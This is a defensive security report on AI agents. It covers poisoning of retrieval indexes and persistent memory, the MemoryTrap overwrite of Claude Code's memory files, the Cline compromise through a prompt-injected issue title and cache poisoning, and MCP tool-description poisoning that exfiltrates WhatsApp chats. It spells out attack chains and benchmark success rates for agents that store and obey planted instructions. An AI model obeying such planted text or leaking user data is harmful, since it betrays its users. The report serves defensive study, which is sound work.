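*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) relies on the similarity between texts planted to support the same false answer. Its filter retrieves ten candidates instead of five, groups similar ones and removes the most suspicious group. Against five planted texts per question, it held the attacks' average success rate across six models to between 1% and 16%, depending on the attack and collection, while discarding up to 10% of the legitimate passages. But it removes only groups of three or more, so it misses a single planted document. It might also discard a legitimate rule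 that appears in three staff handbooks.

Their results also expose a weakness in these studies, which count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response, even beside the right one. In one test, GPT-5 gave the right answer in 99% of its responses and the false one in 13%, so at least 12% contained both. A recruiter who sees two conflicting answers at least has a reason to check.

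Zhurekbay and Liu's team tested five other defences. The most consistent was RobustRAG, which has the model answer from separate groups of passages and then takes a vote among the answers. With this defence, attacks still succeeded 3–44% of the time. AstuteRAG, which has the model compare the passages with its own knowledge, left attack success rates of 4–12% on GPT-5.2 but 31–77% on GPT-5-mini.

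Both defences would probably do worse on a company's own documents. The tests used questions of public knowledge, where several accurate passages may be available and the model may have learned the answer in training. A company's hiring rule may appear on only one page, which was not in the training data. Neither a vote nor what the model learned in training would then help much against a false version of the rule.

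### False facts and instructions

A planted instruction can make an agent do something unrelated to its task, such as sending files to a stranger, and limits on the agent's tools can contain the damage. Damage from planted false facts is harder to contain with tool limits. If a document falsely states that a job no longer requires a degree, a hiring agent may invite the wrong applicants using only tools it is allowed to use. Protection against false facts therefore has to begin with the documents.

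Malicious instructions are hard to get retrieved because they seldom resemble a user's question. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that ordinary malicious instructions never reached the top five results in any of 11 public collections. After the team added about ten tokens chosen by an optimisation program, the instructions almost always reached the top five in most of the collections. This cost as little as $0.21 per targeted question. The attack was less reliable when the attacker guessed the wrong embedding model, and retrieval fell to 10% in one pairing. The team did not test the attack against reranking.

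The researchers then planted a single email in an archive of real company email and asked agents ten common questions about the archive. A GPT-4o agent sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92% to 98% of runs, but ran malicious code in only 2% to 4%. When a team of agents using the same model shared the work, however, the user's login keys were stolen in up to 80% of runs. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code had never seen the email and trusted the code because it came from another agent on the team. Software that passes work between agents should therefore also pass on a record of any outside text that influenced the work.

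### Deciding what may enter the index

No filter in these experiments stops every planted document, so a review should start by listing who can write to each source. A company that trusts its document store is trusting anyone who can add to it unchecked. The list needs to include indirect routes such as wiki comments, imported web pages and shared folders. For the hiring agent, it would show that any applicant can write to the index that holds company policy. Drawing up the list takes staff time, and someone has to revise it whenever the company connects a new source.

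The next requirement is that documents be approved before they enter the index. Jiao and colleagues consider it impractical to verify every document in a large or constantly changing collection. If 200 documents changed each day and each took three minutes, checking them would take ten hours a day. A company can instead require approval only for sources that the agent treats as authoritative, and keep CVs in a separate index. The agent would then search only approved documents when answering questions about policy.

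Limiting retrieval to approved documents lowers recall, the share of relevant passages that a search finds, because a useful answer may exist only in a colleague's unapproved notes. When a rule changes, the agent will also keep giving the old version until someone approves the new one. The approver has to know the subject, because a false claim may not look suspicious. Edits need approval as well as new documents.

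The index should also record where each document came from, who wrote and approved it, and which version it is. This is the best defence against false updates, because the software can use the approval record to work out which rule is current and ignore any claim in the text to be newer. Here too, someone has to do the work of entering the dates and retiring old versions.

*Execution & Tools / Vector DB*, an unsigned security checklist, also recommends an alert for a wave of suspicious insertions. The alert might catch an attacker who plants five texts for each of many questions, but probably not one who edits a single page.

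### Checking access before ranking

The retriever should search only passages that the user is allowed to open. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* calls for permission-aware vector stores. The permission check has to use the user's identity, because the agent's own account may be able to read everything.

Filtering the answer after the model has written it is too late to protect restricted information. Suppose a recruiter with no access to salary records asks which of two finalists to approach first. The model reads both salary requests and recommends the one who asked for less. A filter would find no salary figure in the answer, even though the restricted information shaped it. An agent may also have put that information into an email or a web search before writing its answer.

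Filtering between ranking and generation keeps restricted text away from the model, but it makes the search worse because it doesn't replace the passages it removes. If four of the top five passages are restricted, the user gets only one, even if the next four were permitted and useful. The missing results can also reveal that restricted documents on the subject exist. The unsigned checklist therefore advises storing permissions with the vectors and applying them during the search.

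Stored permissions go out of date. If the index updates them every night, someone removed from a project in the morning can search its files for the rest of the day. The software can prevent this by checking permissions for the few selected passages in the original system before giving them to the model, but this slows the answer. Many vector indexes also use shortcuts to avoid comparing the question with every passage, and these can miss relevant passages when a filter excludes much of the collection. Reviewers should measure recall with the permissions switched on.

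### Separate customers and deleted files

SC Media describes a shared vector database that mixed the data of two corporate clients, so that one client's searches returned the other's proprietary information. It doesn't name the companies, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence. In a shared index, every search has to filter for the right customer, and one missing filter can expose everyone's documents. With a separate index and separate credentials for each customer, the same mistake returns only that customer's own files. Separate indexes take more work to administer, and documents that all customers need, such as a product manual, have to be copied and updated in every index. The vectors need the same protection as the documents, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of the text from them.

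Deleting a file from its original folder doesn't remove the copies in the index, and marking it confidential doesn't restrict them unless the index receives the change. The company should set a maximum delay for these changes to reach the index, perhaps an hour for a withdrawn CV and a few minutes for a file shared by mistake. Reviewers can test the limit by deleting a file that contains an unusual phrase and then searching for the phrase. Short delays require frequent scans, and hiding every file whose status is uncertain lowers recall. Restoring an old index after an attack brings back everything deleted since then, so staff have to repeat those deletions before anyone uses it.

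### Tracing an answer to its passages

The list of sources that the retrieval software can show readers is also worth saving, along with the passages used and each document's version. If someone later finds a planted policy page, the company needs this record to tell which applicants the page affected and which decisions to reopen.

Zou and colleagues object that checking retrieved texts after a wrong answer is slow, because wrong answers have many other causes. This is a fair objection to relying on such checks as the main defence. But a record of the retrieved texts is worth keeping for investigations, because it narrows the search from millions of texts to a handful.

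Keeping the record takes staff time and also creates privacy problems. If the record includes the passages themselves, it becomes another copy of restricted documents, and the company has to manage its access rules and deletions separately. Storing only document and version numbers avoids this, but an investigator can then see what the model read only if the company has kept the old versions. If an applicant has asked the company to delete a CV, investigators may no longer be able to see what the model read in it.

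## Persistent memory that carries planted instructions

An agent's note about a planted document outlasts the document itself, so memory needs its own controls.

### How an agent stores and recalls memories

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, compared four memory designs on an email assistant.

| Design | What it stores | How a memory returns to the context |
|---|---|---|
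| Sliding window | The conversation history, minus the oldest text once the context is full | It never left |
| Searchable history | Past conversations, cut into passages of 512 characters | A search finds the eight passages closest to the user's message |
| Explicit list | Facts the model saves with a tool, usually because the user asked it to remember them | The software inserts the whole list every time |
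| Extracted facts | Short facts that a second model draws from each exchange and reconciles with earlier ones | A search finds the ten closest facts |

An explicit list is the easiest design for a user to check. The two designs that search share a weakness with document retrieval. They never check whether a memory is trustworthy, as *The Price of Safety* (2026) notes. Storing and recalling more helps an agent with long tasks, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that it also gives attackers more opportunities.

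Extraction can drop the source of a memory. A second model might shorten "the CV says this agency tests its candidates" to "this agency tests its candidates", and in a later session nothing in the memory would show the agent that the claim came from the CV. The software often puts recalled memories in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Models give this text more weight than a tool result, so an instruction from an email can gain authority once the agent has stored it.

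### Writing, recall and action

A planted instruction does harm through memory only if the agent stores it, recalls it later and then acts on it. If an agent stores 80% of planted instructions, recalls 90% of those and follows half of the ones it recalls, the attack succeeds 36% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5). Switching to a model that follows every recalled instruction would double the rate to 72%, with storage and recall unchanged. Reviewers need to test each step separately because they could not predict this increase from the final rate alone.

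The test also has to run over several sessions. In the attack that Das and colleagues studied, the agent reads one malicious email and stores an instruction from it. The instruction stays inactive until the user mentions a subject such as tax or health, and then the agent emails the user's message to the attacker. After 100 ordinary sessions, the attack still succeeded in 80–100% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15–85% with GPT-5-mini, depending on the memory design.

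### MemHarmBench

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether agents stored a planted rule and whether they later acted on it. It tested two agent products, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each running on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of the four combinations ran 288 cases three times, for a total of 3,456 attempts. In 192 cases the planted rule arrived in outside content, such as an imported file, and in 96 it was an instruction from a colleague with no authority to set rules. The researchers then removed the malicious content, opened a new session and gave the agent an ordinary task. In one example, a planted note names a different company as the recipient of a reimbursement, and the agent later puts that company in an otherwise correct expense summary.

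The table shows the results for outside content. The last column follows from the team's counts.

| Agent and model | Stored the rule | Followed it later, if stored | Followed it, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

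OpenClaw with Gemini and Claude Code with GPT-5 have the same overall rate, but Claude Code stored more of the planted rules, while OpenClaw followed a larger share of those it stored.

The team also recorded whether the agent finished its task and whether its steps looked abnormal, for example because it kept repeating them. On average, in 56% of the cases where the agent had stored a rule from outside content, it followed the rule and finished the task without any abnormal-looking steps. Monitoring for failed tasks or erratic behaviour would miss all of these cases.

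The storage rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the first session asked the agent to adopt a working convention and the researchers prompted it once more if it stored nothing. Both models are also over a year old. But a smaller test on Claude Code with the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 still found a serious weakness. When the instruction was in a picture on a web page, the agent followed it in a later session in 40% of runs, almost as often as when it was in text (42.5%). With a clean picture, the agent made the attacker's choice in only 2.5% of runs. In six runs of each of the two attacks, the agent made that choice although the researchers had not found the complete rule in its memory, so inspecting the memory can miss a compromise.

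### Models that store an instruction and seem to ignore it

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 410 runs of four sessions each. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules in a document store and save them. The store contained a false rule that a copy of every email must go to an outside address. Two unrelated sessions followed, and in the fourth the user asked for a draft of a project update. The attack counted as a success if the agent sent an email to the attacker's address at any point.

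Seven models sent email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did in some runs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did in 40 runs each, although the attacker's address was in their memory in 40, 33 and 31 of those runs, respectively. However, they had sent almost no email to anyone, because the user had asked only for a draft and had given them nothing to put in it. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send the update, GPT-5.4 also sent it to the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20. The earlier zeros were a result of the task, and a company that tests its agent only on drafts could mistake such a result for resistance to the attack.

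The wording of the stored note also seems to matter. With GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5, the attack succeeded in 11 of the 17 runs where the note was a plain instruction. It failed in all 23 other runs, where the note was a warning, the note asked for verification, or no note mentioned the address. Some models called the save tool without storing the address, so counting calls can be misleading and a tester has to read the entry.

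### Errors in the earlier version

An earlier version of the study reported that most OpenAI models stored the instruction but rarely acted on it. This result came from a bug in the test software, which saved the name of each memory but discarded its text. GPT-5.1 sent the email to the attacker in all ten runs with the bug fixed, and in none when the bug was put back the same day. Leong reran all 29 hosted models and withdrew a claim that removing the recall tool made attacks more likely, which was also based on results affected by the bug. The bug did not affect the larger experiment on defences described below.

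Leong also reran a 46-run test after finding that its document store had been empty. An earlier screen of 21 models, which found no successful attacks in 210 runs, had also used an empty store. Once the store held the malicious document, three Gemini models that had seemed resistant sent the email in one, five and ten of ten runs, respectively. Leong also withdrew a statement that the vendors had heard about the findings before publication.

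A company's own tests can fail in the same ways. Testers should confirm that the agent can retrieve the malicious document and read back what it stored. They should also run the attack on a system they know is vulnerable, to check that the test can detect a successful attack.

### Which defences stop storage and which stop action

Leong tested six defences on nine open-weight models in 5,040 runs, half of them attacks and half controls. The models stored the false rule in every attack run, whichever defence was used. The first four rows of the table show the defences' effect on the seven models whose results held up in later checks. The last four rows come from Das and colleagues, who used software to adapt a different attack to each defence, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

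| Defence | What it stops | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the user's request (two versions) | Nothing | 100% |
| Scanning retrieved documents with a small classifier or a small language model | Nothing | 100% |
| Adding security rules to the system prompt | Nothing | 100% |
| Removing the recall tool | Recall | 0% |
| Storing only what the user wrote | Storage | 0–10% |
| Storing nothing once the agent has read outside content in a session | Storage | 0–5% |
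| Cutting each memory to 80 characters | Some recall | 0–85% |
| Blocking email once outside content, or a memory derived from it, is in the session | Action | 0% |

Filtering the user's request was useless because the planted rule came from a document. The small classifier and the small language model received the document but misclassified it as genuine policy. Three larger models each detected the malicious text in all 50 of their trials and flagged no harmless documents, but every trial used the same malicious text, so a reworded version might go undetected.

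Removing the recall tool works only if the agent has no other way to find the rule. Three other models, from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI, went back to the document store, found the false rule again and sent the email in 33% to 98% of runs. After an attack, a company therefore has to remove the document as well as the memory.

The effective defences also make the agent less useful. In Das and colleagues' tests, the assistant averaged 99% across seven kinds of harmless task when it used Gemini 3.1 Pro and a searchable history. Its average fell to 89% when it stored only the user's words and to 71% when it stored nothing after reading email. Blocking outgoing email also lowered the average to 71%, because the assistant could no longer read a message and then reply to it.

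### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps notes in memory files. In the version that Cisco examined, the first 200 lines of these files went directly into the system prompt. Cisco's researchers found a way to overwrite the files. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, one of the researchers calls this flaw MemoryTrap.

The attack begins when a programmer asks the agent to set up a project from an untrusted source. The agent offers to install the packages the project needs, and the programmer agrees. During installation, the package manager runs the attacker's script. The script overwrites the memory files of every project on the machine and changes a global setting so that the attacker's text enters the context with every prompt. It also changes how the agent starts, so that memory comes back on even if the user has disabled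 it. In the demonstration, the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep an access key for an outside service. It recommended putting the key in a source file that the project would keep and share, and gave no warning.

Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which gives them less authority but doesn't stop a script from overwriting them. Anthropic also told Cisco that it treats scripts running under the user's account as trusted and that users are responsible for checking what they install. This is a fair point about how the attack gets in, since such a script could do plenty of harm without touching the agent. But overwriting the memory let the attacker keep influencing the agent's advice, including on unrelated projects. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco argues that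 memory needs the same governance as secrets and identities. At a minimum, ordinary scripts should not be able to write to an agent's memory or settings.

### Harmless memories that distort tool calls

An accurate memory can cause errors without any attacker. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's private habits, then a professional task to which those habits were irrelevant. In one scenario, the agent remembers that the user skims novels and chooses a quick check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue.

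For each of 105 scenarios, the team measured the share of important tool settings that got worse with the habit in memory, compared with a run without memories. They then subtracted the share that got worse with neutral memories, to exclude the effect of simply having memories. If two of four important settings get worse with the habit in memory and none do with neutral memories, the drift is 0.5. Across the eight models, 38–83% of important settings got worse with the habits in memory, against 5–12% with neutral memories.

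These are worst cases, because the researchers used another model to refine the scenarios until they caused as much drift as possible. The researchers don't estimate how often drift happens in practice. Some of the drift in the tests came from shared words, such as "quick" appearing both in a memory and among a tool's options. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the drift remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

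Real tools have settings of this kind, such as whether a code project is private or public. An automated scan of 6,062 tools flagged 608 as susceptible. The team caused drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and in 3 of 50 unflagged ones. If those samples are typical, over 300 of the unflagged tools are also susceptible, so a scan alone won't find every susceptible tool.

Recording where a memory came from doesn't help, because the user did supply it. An instruction to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings on GPT-5.4 from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A filter removed all the irrelevant memories in these scenarios, but in 50 harder cases it also discarded 39% of the relevant ones. A simpler precaution, which the team did not test, is to have ordinary software choose the important settings. For example, the hiring agent's software could fix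 the number of interviewers so that the agent can't reduce it because a manager dislikes meetings.

### Rules for writing, recalling and deleting memories

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Never store instructions from outside content | Experimental support |
| Never store passwords or access keys | Prudent |
| Record the source of every entry | Experimental support |
| Get approval for entries that change what the agent does | Support from simulated users only |
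| Separate memories by user and task | Prudent |
| Make entries from outside content expire | Prudent, with a measured cost |
| Let users inspect and delete entries | Prudent |
| Be able to undo the effects of a bad source | Experimental support for removal by source; prudent for restoring backups |
| Let no memory grant authority | Experimental support |

A ban on storing anything from outside would stop the hiring agent from remembering an applicant's new phone number. A narrower rule could let it store such facts in fixed fields but not store standing instructions. Checking free text for instructions is less reliable, and *MemPoison* (2026) finds that checking entries one by one misses entries that cause harm only in combination or after a later trigger. Passwords and keys should stay out of memory because an attack like the one on the email assistant could send them to a stranger.

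*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested labels that show a model where each memory came from. It used six current models in 60 simulated sessions of office work, repeated five times, with 150 planted items per model. Without a defence, the items caused a wrong action in 2% of cases with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93% with Llama 4 Maverick. Showing the labels to the model reduced this to 0–1% for four models, but left 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama. The software then enforced the labels, so a memory from outside could not start an action and the user had to confirm any outside value before the agent acted on it. With enforcement, no attack succeeded on five of the models, and 5% succeeded on Llama, always because the simulated user had approved a false value. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a real attacker might do better, especially at persuading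 the user.

With no attacker, the agent completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user when enforcement was on, compared with 89–100% without enforcement. Most of the extra questions came the first time the agent needed a fact from outside, and once the user answered, it didn't have to ask again. The number of extra questions therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent relies on. The software also has to keep trusted and untrusted entries apart when it tidies the memory. When it merged them, the user's own answers became untrusted and the more careful models asked for the same details again.

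Approval depends on the person noticing false values. When the simulated user approved half of them, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time, and a busy recruiter might be no more careful. The approval request should show the exact value and its source. Motwani's software requested approval when the agent was about to use a memory, which avoids questions about entries it never needs. But a standing rule that affects many tasks should probably need approval before the agent stores it.

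Even an approved memory should not give the agent new permissions. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes that a memory gain authority only when at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorises the particular action. Two copies of the same web page would not count as independent sources. If the hiring agent has a stored memory that a recruiter may waive the degree requirement, the software should still check the recruiter's permissions and the approved policy each time.

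Separate memory stores for each user and project would limit the reach of an attack like MemoryTrap, provided that a script running in one project can't write to the other stores. They might also reduce drift, since notes about one vacancy would not come up in work on another.

Expiry limits how long a planted entry can stay in memory, but it has to cover the agent's own notes. In Motwani's tests, expiry that applied only to copied tool results had no effect, because the agent had already put the planted facts in its notes. Expiring all unconfirmed entries from outside sources after 20 sessions also removed some genuine supplier details.

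Users need to see every entry, including its source and any copies. Four of the nine open-weight models in Leong's main experiment stored the false rule under more than one name in nearly every undefended run, so deleting one entry would have left the others. Deleting by source is more thorough if the memory has source labels. Motwani found that none of the saved planted items survived removal by source when the memory had these labels, while 67–93% survived when it did not. But the labels covered everything the agent noted after reading an outside document in a session, so deleting by source could also remove genuine facts. Motwani did not measure how many.

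Restoring a backup is the last resort when nobody can tell which entries are bad. It erases everything the agent has learned since the backup was made, and the company has to know when the attack began to choose the right backup. After an attack like MemoryTrap, staff also have to restore the agent's settings. They should remove the planted document first, or the agent may read it and store the rule again.

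## The Cline compromise and permission isolation

An attack can also outlast a session through ordinary shared storage. Cline, an open-source AI programming tool with about 5 million installations, had an agent that read messages from the public and a separate release process that published new versions. The two had different permissions but shared a cache, which stored files to save time on later runs. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explained how a stranger could use this cache to get from the agent to the release process. Eight days after Khan published, someone released an unauthorised version of Cline.

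### From an issue title to the release process

Cline's developers host their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an issue. On 21 December 2025, they added a Claude-based agent to sort new issues and write first replies. The agent started whenever someone opened an issue, and the software put the issue's title directly into the model's prompt. The agent could edit files, open web pages and run any shell command.

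Khan describes an attack in four stages:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a software package. During installation, the attacker's script runs before the model can inspect it.
2. The script fills the cache with junk. GitHub discards older files once a project's cache exceeds 10 GB, so the script can replace the legitimate files with altered ones.
3. That night, an automatic job builds a test version of Cline. It loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code.
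4. The code copies the credentials that the job uses to publish software.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent's own GitHub credential could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. A reviewer who looked only at this credential might well have approved the agent. But GitHub lets every automated job on a project's main branch use the same cache, even if the job's instructions never mention caching.

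The credentials for publishing test versions of Cline could also publish production versions. Two of the stores that distribute Cline issue credentials per publisher rather than per product, and Cline used one publisher for both. On npm, a public registry of software packages, a credential can be limited to a single package, but Cline published both versions in the same package. Anyone who stole the test credentials could therefore send an update to every user.

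Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure. However, this approval was a step in Cline's own release process, and someone with the npm credential could skip that process and publish directly.

### What Khan demonstrated and what attackers did

Khan demonstrated the first stage in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own key for the model. Claude Opus 4.5 installed his test package in every attempt, although he doesn't say how many he made. He doesn't report trying the later stages on Cline. He bases his case for them on how GitHub's cache works and on his success with the same technique on other projects.

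He reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and sent several reminders, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

Someone else may have got in before then. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly job failed in an unusual way that Khan associates with a cache-poisoning tool he had published. He considers the triage agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm it. On 10 February, an anonymous sender told him they had working credentials for npm and one of the stores. Khan warned Cline, which replied that it had revoked all its publishing credentials, but its staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but it did not list the one still valid.

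On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change apart from the version number was a script that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The release was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) cites the security company StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads.

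Cline says OpenClaw is a legitimate project and posed no security risk. This seems too generous, since thousands of people may have received an agent they had not chosen to install, and in the MemHarmBench tests OpenClaw stored most of the planted rules it read. Still, the attacker could have done far more damage with a different script.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had found. That is likely, but neither Khan nor Cline has shown how the attacker obtained the token.

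### The permission behind each link

| Link in the attack | Permission that should not have been there |
|---|---|
| A stranger's title makes the agent run a command | A shell, in an agent that anyone could start |
| The command installs the attacker's package | Downloads from anywhere, with installation scripts switched on |
| The script replaces files in the cache | Write access to storage that the release process reads |
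| The nightly job runs the altered files | Permission to load files that less trusted jobs can write |
| The test credentials can reach every user | Authority to publish production versions |
| The npm token still works on 17 February | Validity until someone remembers to revoke it |

Strangers have to be able to open issues, so the table doesn't include that permission. Removing any one of the first four permissions would have blocked the route Khan described, and removing the fifth would have limited the damage to people using test versions.

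During the same weeks, Cline kept its plugin for the JetBrains programming tools in a separate repository with separate publishing credentials. The attack never exposed those credentials.

### Identities and the user's rights

Least privilege means giving a component only the access it needs for its current task. Permission isolation means separating identities, credentials and environments so that a hijacked agent cannot use access meant for another task, user or agent. Cline had applied least privilege to the agent's GitHub credential but had not isolated the agent from the release process.

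Each agent should have its own account. If several agents share one, staff can't shut out a hijacked agent without stopping the others, and the log won't show which one acted. The log should also record who made the request, because an action that looks normal for the agent can still be wrong for that person.

Each call should include the requesting user's rights, so that the receiving system allows only what both the agent and the user may do. Suppose the hiring agent's account can open 3,000 applicants' files, the recruiter using the agent can open 200, and the current task concerns one. If the database checks only the agent's account, a hijacked agent can read all 3,000 files. Checking the recruiter's rights as well reduces this to 200, and tying the credential to the task reduces it to one.

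The triage agent's requesting user is a stranger, who can read public code and comment on issues on GitHub but can't normally add labels. A triage agent that adds labels therefore needs more authority than the person who started it. That is probably acceptable, since a maintainer can correct a wrong label in seconds. But the reviewer should record every such exception with the reason for it, and "the agent needs a shell to be flexible" would be a hard reason to defend.

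### Credentials

A model never needs to see a password or access key, because it can write a tool call without one and the software that executes the call can add it. If a key does enter the context, an attacker can try to get the model to repeat it through an injected instruction, and copies may end up in logs or persistent memory.

An agent with a shell can expose keys even when they are kept out of its context. Cline's Claude API key was in the environment where the agent's commands ran, so an attacker's script could read it directly, without going through the model. A safer design keeps the key in a separate service that adds it to the agent's requests and forwards them to the model provider. The service should also limit spending, because a hijacked agent can still send requests through it.

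Credentials should expire soon after the task ends. If the anonymous sender was telling the truth, someone held Cline's npm token for at least a week before using it, and a token that lasted an hour would have expired by then. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens. GitHub now confirms to npm which job is running before that job can publish. Malicious code already running inside the release job could still publish immediately.

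New versions of Cline also carry a signed record of the source code and the job that produced them. The record would help users detect a package that someone published from outside with a stolen token. But a build that loaded poisoned files from the cache would have a genuine record, so the record can't replace isolation.

An organisation should also rehearse revoking a credential. Cline now tests a revoked credential to confirm that it no longer works, instead of relying on a management page.

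### Authorisation at every call

Cline's triage agent had an allow-list that restricted tools only by name. Because the shell was on the list, the agent could run any command.

An authorisation check has to examine the particular call, including who is asking, what action the agent is requesting and which record it would affect. The service that holds the data should make this check, since an attacker may bypass software closer to the model. It should repeat the check on every call, so that a recruiter who loses access during a session can't open any more files.

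Repeated checks slow the agent slightly. If each check takes 20 milliseconds, a task with 50 calls would take one second longer. Writing and updating the rules takes more effort, because someone has to decide what each role may do with each kind of record. Some calls may also need a person's approval, but this should be in addition to the authorisation check, since the person may not know what the requester is allowed to do.

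### Narrow tools, sandboxes and network limits

A triage agent needs to read an issue, search for similar ones and suggest a label. Developers can provide a separate tool for each action. The labelling tool doesn't have to accept an issue number from the model, because the software already knows which issue started the run. If it doesn't accept one, an attacker who controls the model can't use it to relabel other issues.

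Agents that need to run code should run it in a sandbox, an environment with its own files and no access to the rest of the system. Cline's agent already ran on a temporary machine, and Cline gives this as one reason its source code was safe. But the cache remained after the machine was gone. Reviewers should therefore list everything that outlasts the sandbox, including shared folders, package stores and any logs that other programs read.

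The sandbox should have no network access except to destinations the task requires, and even a short list of allowed destinations can permit too much. The package in Khan's example appeared to come from Cline's own repository, because GitHub can present code from someone's copy of a project under the original project's address. A rule that allowed downloads from GitHub would have allowed this package too. An internal store of approved packages, with installation scripts switched off, would have been safer.

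A narrow permission can also have effects outside its apparent boundary. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* concerns a Slack tool that an administrator could restrict to a single private channel. Users might reasonably let an agent post there unsupervised, but Slack's link previews could still send data to an outside server.

Reading public text and publishing software should happen in separate environments that share no machine, cache or credential. Khan recommends that release jobs with production credentials stop using caches, since the integrity of a release matters more than a few minutes of build time. He also recommends publishing test versions under a separate name, from an account that can't publish production versions. If the release team needs something from the triage agent, the software can pass on a label and an issue number without sharing any files.

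### The triage agent before and after

The right-hand column below combines Khan's recommendations with the controls above. Cline removed its agent entirely and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access.

| Permission | December 2025 | Redesigned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the agent | Anyone with a GitHub account | Anyone, up to a set number of runs per hour |
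| Identity | The token GitHub gives an automated job | Its own account, with the issue's author also logged |
| Code | Read the repository | Read public code |
| Issues | Write to issues | Suggest a listed label and a standard reply, for the current issue only |
| Commands | Anything the shell could run | None |
| Files | Create and edit | None |
| Web | Search, and open pages | None |
| Cache | Read and write, shared with the nightly release | None |
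| Key for the model | In the agent's environment | In a separate service |
| Publishing credentials | None directly, but obtainable through the cache | None, and no storage in common with any job that has them |

If a hostile title now takes complete control of the model, the attacker can obtain a wrong label or an unsuitable standard reply, and can use up the hour's runs. The most serious remaining problem may be that the agent labels a real security report as unimportant. Staff can overlook reports even when no agent is involved, as Cline's did with Khan's, so security reports should go straight to a named person.

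The redesigned agent is also less useful because it can't write an original answer or run a user's code to check whether a bug is real. If Cline wanted to test bugs automatically, it could run the code in a second sandbox that has no credentials or network access and returns only whether the test passed.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Many organisations get tools from other companies through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. A program called an MCP server gives the agent a list of tools, each with a description in ordinary language. The agent's software puts these descriptions into the context to guide when the model uses each tool.

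Whoever writes a tool's description can therefore put text in front of the model. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) called attacks that use descriptions this way "tool poisoning". A server can influence the model before the agent uses any of the server's tools. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) compares this to a security system that switches on only after the intruder is inside.

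Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an agent connected to two servers. One gave it access to the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and appeared to offer a random fact of the day. The user approved the second server while its description was harmless. The next time that server started, it supplied a different description containing instructions to send WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the user's chat history. The agent did so without calling the fact-of-the-day tool.

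The agent's software asked the user to confirm the message, but the request was misleading. It showed the recipient only as a phone number, which few people would recognise. The message looked like a short greeting because the stolen history was far to the right, out of view, and the window hid its scrollbar.

Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing the attacker's server would not have helped, because the attack depended only on the model reading the description. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, since the agent had legitimate access to the messages.

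In a second experiment, the researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, without using a malicious server, and the agent leaked the user's contacts. This attack was harder to get working, perhaps because models give tool results less weight than tool descriptions. Invariant Labs gives no success rates for either attack, and the models are from early 2025, so the demonstrations don't show how often a current agent would comply.

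The second experiment also shows that vetting servers is not enough on its own. Under a stronger control, ordinary software would set the recipient based on the user's choice. If the user asks to reply to a particular contact, the software would look up that contact's number and reject any other. This would have blocked both attacks, though users would have to enter new numbers themselves.

### Vetting tools and watching for changes

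Organisations should connect agents only to servers on an allow-list, and the agent must not be able to add to the list. Each entry must name an owner and list the enabled tools, their full descriptions and the credentials they receive. Approving a whole server is too broad if the task needs only one of its tools.

A reviewer should read every description as a set of instructions to the model. The vendor PolicyLayer (2026) warns that many programs cut descriptions short when they display them, so the reviewer may have to get the complete text from the server. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the security company Elastic, describe a basic way to use a language model to look for malicious descriptions. This may help with a long list, but it is a probabilistic control and can't replace a reviewer.

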